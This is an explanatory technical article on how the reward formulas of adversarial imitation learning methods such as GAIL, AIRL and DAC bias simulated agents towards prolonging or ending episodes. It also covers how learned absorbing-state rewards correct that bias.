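# Survival and termination bias in the rewards of adversarial imitation learning

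## How adversarial imitation turns a classifier into a reward

Adversarial imitation learning methods train an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment, to behave like an expert. A second program, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's recorded steps from the agent's. For each step, it outputs the probability that the step came from the expert, and a fixed formula turns that probability into a reward for the agent. In tasks where an attempt can end early, the formula can give the agent an incentive to prolong the attempt (survival bias) or cut it short (termination bias), regardless of what the expert did.

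Adversarial imitation is part of imitation learning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define as learning how to act by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, which may be people or programs. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network on recordings of the expert to predict the expert's action in each situation. Small mistakes lead the network into situations that the expert never met, where it makes larger ones. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by searching for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, but many of its algorithms must solve a complete learning problem for every candidate reward.

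Adversarial methods still learn by trial and error but drop that inner search. They need few demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best-known adversarial method can learn most tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo from 200 recorded steps from four expert episodes, although the agent may take up to 25 million steps of its own.

### States, returns and occupancy

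A toy problem from Kostrikov and colleagues illustrates the basic terms. Its three states are like a first room, a second room and an exit. From the first room, the agent can only walk into the second. From the second, it can go back or leave by the exit. The expert walks straight through in two steps. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an episode is one attempt from start to finish.

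Suppose the task pays 1 for leaving. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common value, the expert's return is 0.99. An agent that goes back once before leaving takes four steps and gets 0.99³, or about 0.970. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise its expected return. In imitation learning the agent never observes the task's own reward, so its rewards must come from another source.

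The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and does a at step t)

For the expert, this gives 1 for walking into the second room and 0.99 for leaving. For the agent that goes back once, it gives 1 + 0.99² ≈ 1.980 for walking into the second room, 0.99 for going back and 0.970 for leaving. The expected return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its state-action pair. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under any reward that depends only on state and action. By an older theorem, only one policy fits a given occupancy measure, so an agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert's policy.

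A discriminator compares the share of steps that each kind of step makes up, rather than the total count, because its training batches usually hold equal numbers of expert and agent steps. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) use this set-up in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, for which they trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices. In the toy problem, about half of the expert's steps are spent entering the second room and about half leaving. The agent spends about half of its steps entering the second room, a quarter going back and a quarter leaving.

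### The training loop

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, the first method in the family. GAIL adapts the idea of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real photographs. It repeats four steps.

1. *Collect behaviour.* The agent runs its current policy in the environment and stores every state-action pair it visits.
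2. *Train the discriminator.* Write D(s,a) for the probability that a pair came from the expert. An update to the network's weights raises the average of log D over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1−D) over the agent's, which is the standard objective for a classifier with two classes.
3. *Compute rewards.* Each pair that the agent visited earns −log(1−D). The reward is close to zero where the discriminator is sure that it has the agent in front of it, and it grows without limit as D approaches 1.
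4. *Improve the policy.* A reinforcement-learning algorithm treats these numbers as ordinary rewards. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization, which restricts how far one update can move the policy, since the estimates behind each update are noisy.

The loop then repeats with the new policy. The discriminator keeps learning, so the same action in the same state can receive a different reward in the next round.

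In the toy problem an ideal discriminator, facing the agent that goes back once, outputs the expert's share of a pair divided by the two shares together. For entering the second room that is 0.5. For leaving, which takes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, it is about 2/3, and for going back it is 0. The rewards come to 0.693, 1.099 and 0 in natural logarithms. (Kostrikov and colleagues print 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are the same quantities in base 10.)

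An image generator can learn from gradients passed back through the classifier. An agent generally has no formula for how the environment turns its actions into the states that follow, so gradients cannot be passed back through the environment. Adversarial imitation therefore turns the classifier's output into a reward for the agent.

Ho and Ermon proved that with an ideal discriminator the loop minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant and an optional bonus for randomness in the policy. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. On their simulated locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

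*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) keeps the loop but builds the policy's action probabilities into the discriminator, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)). This design lets one extract a reward function, with suitable restrictions on f, and reuse it after the environment changes. The method, AIRL, also changes the policy's reward to log D − log(1−D), which is positive when D exceeds one half and negative when D is below it.

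### Papers that reverse D

From here on, D is the probability that a pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, in which D is high for the agent and the policy minimises a cost of log D. Replacing D with 1−D and negating the cost gives the reward −log(1−D) from step 3.

The discriminator-actor-critic paper by Kostrikov and colleagues uses both conventions. Its training objective makes D high for the agent, as in GAIL, but the reward formulas in the next section only make sense if D is high for the expert. (The objective also maximizes over the policy, where GAIL minimizes.) A programmer who copied the objective and the reward −log(1−D) literally would reward the agent most for the steps that the discriminator is most confident came from the agent.

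The names of these rewards are as ambiguous as the symbols. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, take D as the probability that a sample came from the expert and give GAIL's reward as log D. Orsini and colleagues define D the same way but give GAIL's reward as −log(1−D). They call log D a natural option that they had not come across in the literature, although Kostrikov and colleagues had described it three years earlier as a frequent choice for tasks with a penalty per step. "The GAIL reward" can therefore mean a number that is never negative or one that is never positive, depending on the paper, so it is safer to identify the reward by its formula.

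### Four formulas for the reward

In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) describe two stages in deriving a reward from the discriminator. The discriminator first estimates how often the expert visits a state-action pair relative to how often the agent does. A reward assignment function then converts this estimate into a reward. They note that most research has focused on the estimate.

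The natural unit for the estimate is the log density ratio,

ℓ(s,a) = log( ρ_expert(s,a) / ρ_agent(s,a) ).

The log ratio ℓ is 0 where expert and agent visit a state-action pair equally often, and 0.693 where the expert visits it twice as often. For an ideal discriminator, D/(1−D) equals the ratio of expert to agent visit frequencies, so ℓ = log D − log(1−D). This is also the discriminator network's raw output, before a final function maps it to the range from 0 to 1. A trained network only approximates the ideal, and the approximation may be poor if the network has only a few hundred expert steps to learn from.

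Any formula in D can be rewritten in terms of ℓ. Since 1−D = 1/(1+exp ℓ), the positive reward −log(1−D) equals log(1+exp ℓ), the softplus function. It stays near zero when ℓ is very negative and is close to ℓ when ℓ is large and positive. Similarly, the negative reward log D equals −softplus(−ℓ). The sum of the positive and negative rewards is ℓ, the signed reward.

| Reward | In D | In ℓ | Range | At D = 0.5 | At D = 2/3 |
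|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −log(1−D) | softplus(ℓ) | above 0, no upper limit | 0.693 | 1.099 |
| Negative | log D | −softplus(−ℓ) | below 0, no lower limit | −0.693 | −0.405 |
| Signed (AIRL) | log D − log(1−D) | ℓ | any number | 0 | 0.693 |
| FAIRL | −[D/(1−D)] · log[D/(1−D)] | −ℓ·exp(ℓ) | no lower limit, at most 1/e ≈ 0.368 | 0 | −1.386 |

The column for D = 0.5 matters because training is supposed to end there. Once the agent matches the expert, an ideal discriminator can do no better than chance on any pair. At every step, the agent then receives 0.693 under the positive reward, −0.693 under the negative one, and 0 under the other two.

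The first three rewards rise with ℓ, but FAIRL's peaks at ℓ = −1, where the agent visits a pair about 2.7 times as often as the expert does. It falls steeply once ℓ is positive, so the agent is heavily penalised for pairs that it visits less often than the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues, who introduced FAIRL, interpret this as a push to cover the expert's behaviour from the outside in. In the large comparison by Orsini and colleagues, FAIRL did much worse than the other formulas. They suspect the cause is the exponential in its formula, which can produce enormous rewards.

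In theory, the positive reward corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, and the signed reward and FAIRL correspond to the two directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The negative reward corresponds to a divergence that has no name. Orsini and colleagues state that these results assume all episodes have the same length. The appendix by Ghasemipour and colleagues covers that case and one other, in which every step has the same fixed probability of being the last. In both cases, the agent cannot influence when an episode ends.

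### How an episode ends

In many tasks, an episode can end when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as when a simulated robot falls over or a robotic hand drops the pen it should be turning. The exit in the toy problem is also a terminal state. A time limit, by contrast, ends the episode after a set number of steps, whatever state the agent is in.

The expert's episodes can end under a different rule from the agent's. Orsini and colleagues ran two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail, in which the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The human demonstrators had no time limit and stopped when they judged the task done, sometimes after more than 200 steps.

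The return and the occupancy measure are infinite sums over time steps, but an episode that reaches a terminal state is finite. Textbooks handle this by adding an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters after the terminal state and never leaves, whatever action it takes. Every action there earns zero reward, so the return is unchanged and the same formula works for tasks that end and tasks that don't.

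Programs rarely represent the absorbing state explicitly. A typical reinforcement-learning algorithm estimates the future return from each state, and trains that estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. When the next state is terminal, the program replaces the next state's estimate with zero. At a time limit it can keep the estimate, because the robot was still on its feet and the task could have continued.

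GAIL and AIRL adopted the convention of giving zero reward after a terminal state, often without stating it, as Kostrikov and colleagues observe. Someone who writes a task's rewards by hand can choose them with that zero in mind. In adversarial imitation, the rewards before termination come from the discriminator, whose training data contain no absorbing states. The reward after termination remains zero whichever reward function in the table is used, so the sign of the earlier rewards affects episode length.

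## Why the sign of the reward changes how long the agent stays

### A constant added to every step

Take any task and add the same number c, a reward offset, to the reward for every step. If an episode lasts T steps and the agent earns nothing afterwards, its return changes by

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c · (1−γᵀ) / (1−γ).

The agent's behaviour affects the change in return only through the episode length T. A positive offset c favours long episodes because every extra step adds to the return, while a negative c favours short ones because every extra step subtracts from it.

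An agent that has matched the expert receives 0.693 per step under the positive reward and −0.693 under the negative reward. With γ = 0.99, these rewards add up as follows.

| Steps before the episode ends | Sum of discount weights | Return at 0.693 per step | Return at −0.693 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 10 | 9.56 | 6.6 | −6.6 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 43.9 | −43.9 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 69.3 | −69.3 |

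Discounting concentrates the effect early in an episode. Going from 10 steps to 11 adds 0.627 to the discounted return, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds 0.00003. The offset therefore matters most when the agent can choose between ending the episode very soon and continuing for a long time, as a walking robot can when it is about to lose its balance.

If every episode has the same length, the offset shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. The same is true if episodes never end, when the shift is c/(1−γ) for every policy. A large offset can still slow learning, because the algorithm has to estimate a large number that doesn't help it choose actions. Textbooks on reinforcement learning include a pair of exercises on this. In the first, the student proves that only the differences between rewards matter in an endless task, not their signs.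 In the second, the student works out whether this still holds for a task with episodes, such as running a maze.

The sign of the reward affects how long the agent stays when the agent can end the episode, because it then collects reward only for the steps it stays. Suppose an agent in a maze receives −1 per step until it gets out, with no discounting. A route of 10 steps scores −10 and a route of 20 steps scores −20. Adding 2 to every step changes the scores to +10 and +20, so the slower route wins, and an agent that never exits scores even higher. If every episode instead runs for exactly 50 steps, with a reward of 0 per step after the agent escapes, the two routes still score −10 and −20. Adding 2 to all 50 steps then gives +90 and +80, so the shorter route still wins.

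The positive and negative rewards from the discriminator are close relatives of this example. Both contain half of the signed reward:

−log(1−D) = ½ · [log D − log(1−D)] + b

log D = ½ · [log D − log(1−D)] − b

where b = −½ · log(D(1−D)).

The part in square brackets compares the agent's step with the expert's. The term b is smallest at D = 0.5, where it equals 0.693, and it grows as D moves towards 0 or 1, reaching 1.204 at both 0.1 and 0.9. So the positive reward adds at least 0.693 to every step, and the negative reward subtracts at least that much, whether or not the step resembles the expert's. A programmer who uses an existing implementation of GAIL may get this bonus without choosing it. For example, the open-source library imitation, which implements imitation-learning algorithms, computes GAIL's reward in the positive form.

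### Looping in the three-state example

In the three-state problem of Kostrikov and colleagues, with a rival policy that goes back once before leaving, the positive reward is 0.693 for entering the second room, 1.099 for leaving and 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99 the two returns are

expert: 0.693 + γ · 1.099 ≈ 1.78

one loop: 0.693 + γ · 0 + γ² · 0.693 + γ³ · 1.099 ≈ 2.44.

The discriminator correctly classifies going back as something the expert never does and gives it zero reward. Looping still gives a higher return. Delaying the reward for leaving by two steps lowers the return by about 0.02, while entering the room a second time adds 0.68.

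Kostrikov and colleagues state that for the expert's path to have the higher return, the reward for entering must be less than (1−γ²)/γ times the reward for leaving. At γ = 0.99 this limit is about 2%, but the actual ratio is 63%. The paper's use of base-10 logarithms does not affect the ratio, because changing the base multiplies both rewards by the same factor. With these two rewards, the expert's path has the higher return only for a more short-sighted agent, with γ below about 0.73. The paper concludes that, with this reward, GAIL can converge to the expert only for certain values of γ, which depend heavily on the task.

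Further training of the discriminator corrects the problem only weakly, even though an agent that loops more looks less like the expert. Suppose the agent loops k times before leaving. Half of its steps still enter the second room, as for the expert, so D stays at 0.5 there and the reward stays at 0.693. Leaving makes up one step in 2k+2, so D for leaving rises to (k+1)/(k+2) and its reward becomes log(k+2), which is 2.5 after 10 loops and 6.9 after 1,000.

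Leaving is the better choice only if this reward exceeds what the agent can get by continuing to loop, γ · 0.693/(1−γ²). At γ = 0.99 that threshold is 34.5, which log(k+2) does not reach until the agent makes about 10¹⁵ loops per episode. At γ = 0.9 it is 3.3, and the discriminator would stop the looping at around 25 loops per episode. Programs often cap the reward to keep training stable, by never letting 1−D fall below some small ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the reward for a step cannot exceed 18.4, so at γ = 0.99 it never gets high enough to make leaving the better choice.

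In real tasks, an agent can linger more easily than by walking back and forth. Kostrikov and colleagues mention agents with continuous controls that stay close to states on the expert's trajectory by making tiny movements. Staying forever at a reward of r per step is worth r/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 it beats a single final reward as soon as r exceeds 1% of that reward. Kostrikov and colleagues credit Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell with describing this behaviour in 1999, in work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to a task to speed up learning.

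### Why a perfect copy of the expert does not stay one

So far the agent has started with a loop in its behaviour. Suppose instead that it has already copied the expert exactly. Each of the expert's two steps has a reward of 0.693. Neither the expert nor the agent ever goes back, so the data do not determine the value of D for going back. We assume the reward for going back is 0, the lowest value the positive reward can take.

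Standing in the second room, the agent can leave and collect 0.693. Or it can go back for nothing, enter the room again one step later and leave one step after that, which is worth 0.693 · (γ + γ²). Going back is better whenever

γ + γ² > 1, that is, γ > (√5−1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

At γ = 0.99, going back is worth 1.37, about twice as much as leaving, so the expert's policy is not a best response to the discriminator it produces. If the agent tries going back even occasionally, the reinforcement-learning step will make that action more likely. Training can therefore reach a perfect copy of the expert and then move away from it.

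Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, reach the same number by a different route. They imagine an oracle discriminator that is never wrong: it pays a fixed R for the expert's action in any state and 0 for every other action. An expert who finishes the task in p steps earns

R · (1−γᵖ)/(1−γ).

Their rival follows the expert for p−1 steps and then, with the goal one step away, alternates forever between an action that the expert would not take and one that it would. The rival earns

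R · (1−γᵖ⁻¹)/(1−γ) + R · γᵖ/(1−γ²).

The first p−1 rewards are the same for both and cancel, so we only need to compare the expert's last reward, γᵖ⁻¹R, with the sum of the rival's endless series, γᵖR/(1−γ²). The sum is at least as large when γ ≥ 1−γ², the same condition as before, which doesn't depend on R or the length of the path. At γ = 0.99, the sum is about 50 times as large as the last reward.

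The two calculations agree because a detour brings the agent back to the choice it faced before, so if one detour increases the agent's total reward, the next one does too. The oracle calculation also shows that the incentive to loop doesn't depend on a badly trained discriminator. More demonstrations or a bigger network would bring a real discriminator closer to the oracle, but the oracle's rewards still favour looping.

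The argument requires an environment where the agent can undo its actions. Jena and colleagues themselves give the example of a robot that breaks the glass it was supposed to pick up and cannot return to its starting state. Where a way back exists, even a long one can be worth taking. At γ = 0.99, the agent can spend 68 unrewarded steps returning to a state where it can repeat one rewarded step, and still collect more discounted reward than it would without the detour.

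### Quitting under the negative reward

With log D, every step gives a negative reward, and ending the episode stops these penalties. Kostrikov and colleagues mention that this makes agents collapse in tasks that reward survival, but say only that similar reasoning shows it. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose, illustrates the reasoning. Once the agent hops as the expert does, D = 0.5 and each step gives a reward of −0.693. With a discount factor of 0.99, hopping for 1,000 steps gives a total of −69.3. If the agent falls over at once, it receives only a single penalty of log D for the falling step, however unlike the expert that step may be.

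The discriminator can in principle penalize the fall enough to deter it, but only by outputting a D below e^(−69.3), or roughly 10⁻³⁰. A few hundred expert steps are too little data to justify a probability that small, and a cap on the size of the reward rules out such a large penalty altogether.

In the three-state problem, by contrast, the agent with the negative reward leaves in two steps, like the expert. Going back has a D of 0 and therefore an unlimited penalty. But a constant penalty of 0.693 per step would produce the same behavior without a discriminator, because there is only one way out and the expert takes the shortest path to it.

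The analysis changes when an episode can end in more than one way. Jena and colleagues describe a simulated room in which the agent has to reach a goal and the episode also ends if it touches lava. Their experts' episodes lasted around ten steps. Suppose the agent can reach the lava in two steps, and the expert might also take the first. At D = 0.5, the full path to the goal has a total penalty of 6.6. The lava path has a smaller penalty unless the discriminator assigns a probability below about 1 in 400 that the fatal step came from the expert. That is difficult, though a well-trained classifier might manage it. If the path to the goal took 100 steps, the probability would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁹. Termination bias is therefore a much bigger threat in long tasks, where the agent avoids more steps by ending the episode early.

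Either bias can look like skill when it favors the behavior the task rewards. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning and imitation learning, adapts the three-state problem to test for this. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a terminal state and end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in the version called EarlyTerm+, so the right policy is to stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the right policy is to leave. An algorithm with a built-in preference for staying or leaving will do well on one version and badly on the other, so a good score on only one is little evidence that the algorithm learned the task.

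*DERAIL* attributes this bias to implementations that "incorrectly" assign terminal states a value of zero. "Incorrectly" is a better description for learned rewards than for hand-written ones, because a discriminator only compares two sets of steps, which gives no information about the value of a terminal state.

### The signed reward early in training

The signed reward is 0 once agent and expert match, so a perfect copy gains nothing by lengthening or shortening its episodes. Before then, the reward tends to favour termination. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that the discriminator easily tells an untrained agent's steps from the expert's, so almost every step receives a low D. At D = 0.1 the signed reward is −2.2. The discounted total is −21 over ten such steps and −220 over a thousand, so the agent can avoid a large penalty by ending the episode early. They report that learned agents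 commonly do so instead of trying to imitate the expert.

Even for a skilled agent, the signed reward ℓ is negative on average unless the agent's distribution of steps is identical to the expert's. Averaged over the agent's own steps, ℓ equals minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is positive whenever they differ. For example, suppose the expert spends 90% of its steps walking and 10% standing still, while the agent divides its steps equally. The reward is 0.588 for each walking step and −1.609 for each standing step, so the agent averages −0.511 per step. The negative rewards fall on the steps that the agent takes more often than the expert, in this case standing still.

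Early falls make this worse. Suppose the expert's episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the agent copies the first ten exactly and then falls. Suppose also that those ten steps look different from all later ones. Each makes up 10% of the agent's steps and 0.1% of the expert's, so ℓ = log(0.01) ≈ −4.6. The agent receives that penalty at every step even though it copied the expert. Under this discriminator, the total penalty is 44.0 for ten steps but would be only 22.6 if the agent fell after five. The positive reward would have given about 0.01 for each of the same steps, which is very little but enough to keep the agent upright.

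The discriminator also gives the agent a reason to survive, because the expert's eleventh step, which the agent never reaches, would earn a large positive reward. Whether the agent learns to survive depends on whether it happens to get past step ten often enough to find that reward before it has learned to fall sooner. Consistent with this, Kostrikov and colleagues describe poor policies and unstable training with the signed reward in tasks that require survival. The bias of the signed reward fades as imitation improves, whereas under the positive and negative rewards it is still 0.693 per step when imitation is perfect.

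### Why the matching guarantee does not prevent this

Ho and Ermon's proof implies that GAIL should match the agent's occupancy measure to the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation among several agents, still restates this result. Yet the three-state agent abandons the expert's policy as soon as it tries going back. The proof and the example are both correct, but they concern different sums.

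Ho and Ermon set their theory in an infinite horizon, where every episode goes on forever. They require an occupancy measure to satisfy a balance equation in each state s:

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s|s′,a) · ρ(s′,a),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s|s′,a) is the probability that action a in state s′ leads to s, and the sum on the right runs over all s′ and a. In words, the agent is in a state either because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere else. Now add up these equations over all states. The starting probabilities sum to 1 and so do the probabilities of arriving somewhere, which leaves

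M = 1 + γM, and so M = 1/(1−γ),

where M is the total mass of the occupancy measure, the sum of all its entries. It is the same for every policy. At γ = 0.99 it is 100.

An offset of c therefore adds 100c to every policy's return and favours none of them. Ho and Ermon's derivation allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, so the reward is positive everywhere. With fixed mass, this restriction does not limit which policies the costs can favour, because shifting any bounded cost below zero leaves its ranking of the policies unchanged.

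If a program stops counting at the terminal state, the total discounted mass is (1−γᵀ)/(1−γ), which grows with the length of the episode. In the three-state problem, the expert's mass is 1.99 and that of the agent that loops once is 3.94. The remaining 98.01 and 96.06 belong to the absorbing state, where in theory the agent stays forever. The program assigns no reward to that time, so the agent can raise its return by moving mass from the absorbing state to the states before it.

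Restoring the absorbing state's missing mass removes the 0.618 threshold. If the agent matches the expert everywhere, D is 0.5 in the absorbing state too, and each step there gives a reward of 0.693. Leaving the second room then starts an endless series of these rewards, worth 69.3 at γ = 0.99. Going back gives zero reward and delays the series by one step, which reduces its value to 68.6. Leaving is better for every γ below 1, as the theory predicts. Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, which is to learn a reward for the absorbing state, relies on this. Without the absorbing state, changing D for going back can't fix the positive reward, because the reward for going back is already at its minimum of zero.

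The discriminator also provides little information about episode length, because it compares shares of steps rather than total counts. If an expert hops in a steady rhythm for 1,000 steps and an agent hops in the same rhythm for 100 and then falls, their steps look alike apart from the fall and the first few hops, and D will be near 0.5 for almost all of them. How long the agent learns to continue then depends mostly on the sign of the reward.

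Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on tasks that can end early, and not all the results fit the argument so far. In Hopper, both the survival bonus and the task favor long episodes, so near-expert scores are expected whether or not the agent matches the expert well. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. It loses a point at each step, and the episode ends at the top. A positive reward should encourage the agent to prolong the episode to the 200-step limit. Yet with a single demonstration GAIL scored −101.55, against −98.75 for the expert and −200 for random actions. It did about as well on Acrobot, which also rewards finishing early, with −77.26 against the expert's −75.25.

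The paper gives only the positive form of the reward, and its experimental details do not explain these scores. Perhaps the incentive to stay longer was too weak to undo what the agents had learned from the discriminator, for instance because they rarely found a rewarding loop. Or perhaps the experiments' code did not use the published formula for every task. The scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

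## Giving the end of an episode a learned reward

Kostrikov and colleagues trace the bias to the zero reward after a terminal state. Their method, discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), instead computes that reward from the discriminator, using the same formula as for rewards earlier in the episode. The agent therefore no longer gains or loses just because rewards stop when the episode ends.

The blog post *Fujimoto et al., 2018 and Kostrikov et al., 2018* (2018) recounts that a reviewer of the DAC paper blamed the problems on incorrect implementations of the environment, not on the algorithms. If the reviewer is right, GAIL's theory doesn't need to change. Kostrikov and colleagues' ICLR 2019 abstract comes close to this view. It describes the remedy as extending the environment with absorbing states, which makes the rewards unbiased and independent of the task.

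Chirra and colleagues credit Fu and colleagues with bringing the absorbing state into adversarial imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that AIRL, Fu and colleagues' method, leaves that state's reward at zero. DAC adds a learned reward for the absorbing state.

### How DAC computes the value of an ending

DAC changes the training loop as follows.

1. *Wrap the expert's episodes.* If an episode ends in a terminal state, the program redirects its last step to the absorbing state. It then appends one more step, from the absorbing state to itself. An episode that stops at a time limit stays as it was.
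2. *Mark the absorbing state.* Every state gets one extra number, an indicator, which is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 for all others. In the absorbing state, the program sets every other number, such as a joint angle or a speed, to zero.
3. *Wrap the agent's episodes.* The program treats them in the same way before storing them.
4. *Train the discriminator on both sets.* The absorbing state is an input like any other. An ideal discriminator's output for it is above 0.5 if it makes up a larger share of the expert's steps than of the agent's, and below 0.5 if it makes up a smaller share.
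5. *Compute rewards.* The formula that turns D into a reward applies in the absorbing state as well. The paper's pseudocode uses the signed reward, but the positive or negative reward would also work here.

Write s_a for the absorbing state and r(s_a) for its learned reward. From the last real step onwards, the agent's return is

R_T = r(s_T,a_T) + γ·r(s_a) + γ²·r(s_a) + … = r(s_T,a_T) + γ·r(s_a)/(1−γ).

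At γ = 0.99, the last term is 99 times r(s_a). A program can calculate this term directly from the closed form, or it can learn the value of the absorbing state by bootstrapping, as it learns every other value. Bootstrapping trains the estimate towards r(s_a) plus γ times the current estimate. Kostrikov and colleagues chose bootstrapping because the closed form was "much less stable" in practice.

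They don't say why, but the factor of 99 is a likely reason. If an update to the discriminator moves D(s_a) from 0.5 to 0.6, the signed reward rises from 0 to 0.405, and the closed form immediately raises the target for the last step by 40. Bootstrapping spreads the same change over many updates, but this also makes it slow. An estimate that starts at zero needs 69 updates to get halfway to its final value, even if every update moves it all the way to its current target. While the estimate is catching up, the value of the ending is too close to zero and part of the old bias remains.

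DAC's other changes are meant to reduce the number of environment steps that training needs. GAIL trains on fresh steps from the current policy, whereas DAC stores all the agent's steps and reuses them, recalculating their rewards with the latest discriminator. The policy learns with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can use old data. Because the discriminator also trains on stored steps, it compares the expert with a mixture of all the agent's policies so far. In theory the stored steps need weights to correct for this, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that the algorithm worked well without them. They report that DAC needs about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL on average.

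### Why a constant offset no longer matters

Suppose again that every step carries an offset c and that the episode lasts T steps. The real steps add c·(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ) to the return. The absorbing state now carries the offset too, which adds γᵀ·c/(1−γ). The sum is

c·(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ) + γᵀ·c/(1−γ) = c/(1−γ).

The length T has cancelled out. Every policy gains the same amount, just as in a task that never ends.

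The 1999 work on reward shaping by Ng, Harada and Russell leads to the same result. They found that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from s to s′, where Φ(s) is a number assigned to state s, called its potential. Over an episode, these bonuses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

To get a constant offset from this formula, set Φ to −c/(1−γ) in every ordinary state and to 0 in the terminal state. The bonus for a step between ordinary states is then

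−γc/(1−γ) + c/(1−γ) = c,

and the bonus for a step into the terminal state is

0 + c/(1−γ) = c + γc/(1−γ).

So a constant offset c is harmless if the agent receives a final reward of γc/(1−γ) when the episode ends. A program that stops adding up rewards at the terminal state omits this final reward. For an agent that matches the expert under the positive reward, c is 0.693 and the omitted reward is 68.6 at γ = 0.99. DAC supplies it by giving the agent 0.693 for each step in the absorbing state.

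In the three-state problem, the expert's path now has the higher return even while the agent is still looping, if the discriminator is trained on the absorbing state at the frequency given by the occupancy measure. An ideal discriminator then gives a reward of 0.409 for entering the second room, 0 for going back, and 0.703 both for leaving and for each step in the absorbing state.

| Reward after the exit | Agent that produced D | Return of the expert's path | Return with one loop |
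|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Loops once | 1.78 | 2.44 |
| Learned | Loops once | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| Learned | Matches the expert | 69.3 | 68.6 |

The margin is only about 1% of the total return. Nearly all of the return comes from the absorbing state, which both paths reach, and the loop lowers the return by about one step's reward. A learning algorithm has to estimate large values accurately to distinguish the two paths.

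The change is larger under the negative reward. In Hopper, deterring a fall no longer requires a D of about 10⁻³⁰ on the fatal step. The agent keeps receiving log D(s_a) after it falls, whereas hopping like the expert earns −0.693 per step, so falling is worse whenever D(s_a) is below 0.5. Even a mediocre classifier should push D(s_a) below that threshold, because an expert that hops until the time limit contributes no absorbing steps to the data, while an agent that falls contributes one per fall.

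### The Kuka and AIRL experiments

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction in 2018 on two simulated tasks that penalize every step. A Kuka robot arm faces three blocks on a table. In one task, it has to reach a given block in as few frames as possible. In the other, it has to push one block until it is next to another. People demonstrated the tasks by wearing a virtual-reality headset and steering the gripper with a hand controller, so the recordings were noisy and not always efficient. Despite the penalty, the experimenters scored the agents only on whether they completed the task.

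With the positive reward and no treatment of absorbing states, the agent failed completely, even with 600 full demonstrations, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the human operators. More data therefore did not remove the bias, as expected from the previous section's argument about the oracle discriminator.

However, this comparison may not isolate the effect of the absorbing state. The failing agent used −log(1−D), while DAC's pseudocode uses log D − log(1−D). If Kostrikov and colleagues ran DAC as printed, they changed both the reward formula and how they handled the end of an episode. The signed reward alone would have removed much of the agent's incentive to prolong the episode.

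A second experiment separates the two changes by comparing agents with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state, all using AIRL's discriminator with TD3. Kostrikov and colleagues present it as evidence that the signed reward needs the correction too. They report both experiments as learning curves without final scores, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

### One absorbing step per episode

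In the theory, the agent stays in the absorbing state forever, but DAC's pseudocode adds only one absorbing step to the data for each finished episode. In the three-state problem, that step makes up a third of the discriminator's expert data, whereas the absorbing state accounts for 98% of the expert's occupancy measure.

If the agent matches the expert and the program records both in the same way, this makes no difference. Both sets then contain the same share of absorbing steps, so D(s_a) is 0.5 whatever that share is. Before the agent matches the expert, the reward for the absorbing state can be far from its theoretical value. The table shows the absorbing state's log density ratio ℓ, which is also its signed reward, for an expert and an agent that both always reach a terminal state but after different numbers of steps (γ = 0.99).

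| Expert's steps | Agent's steps | ℓ with one stored step per episode | ℓ from the occupancy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2.22 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10 | −2.22 | −0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.69 | 10.05 |

The reward for finishing has the right sign in every row, positive for a slow agent and negative for a hasty one. The only error is in the strength of the incentive, which can be too great or too small.

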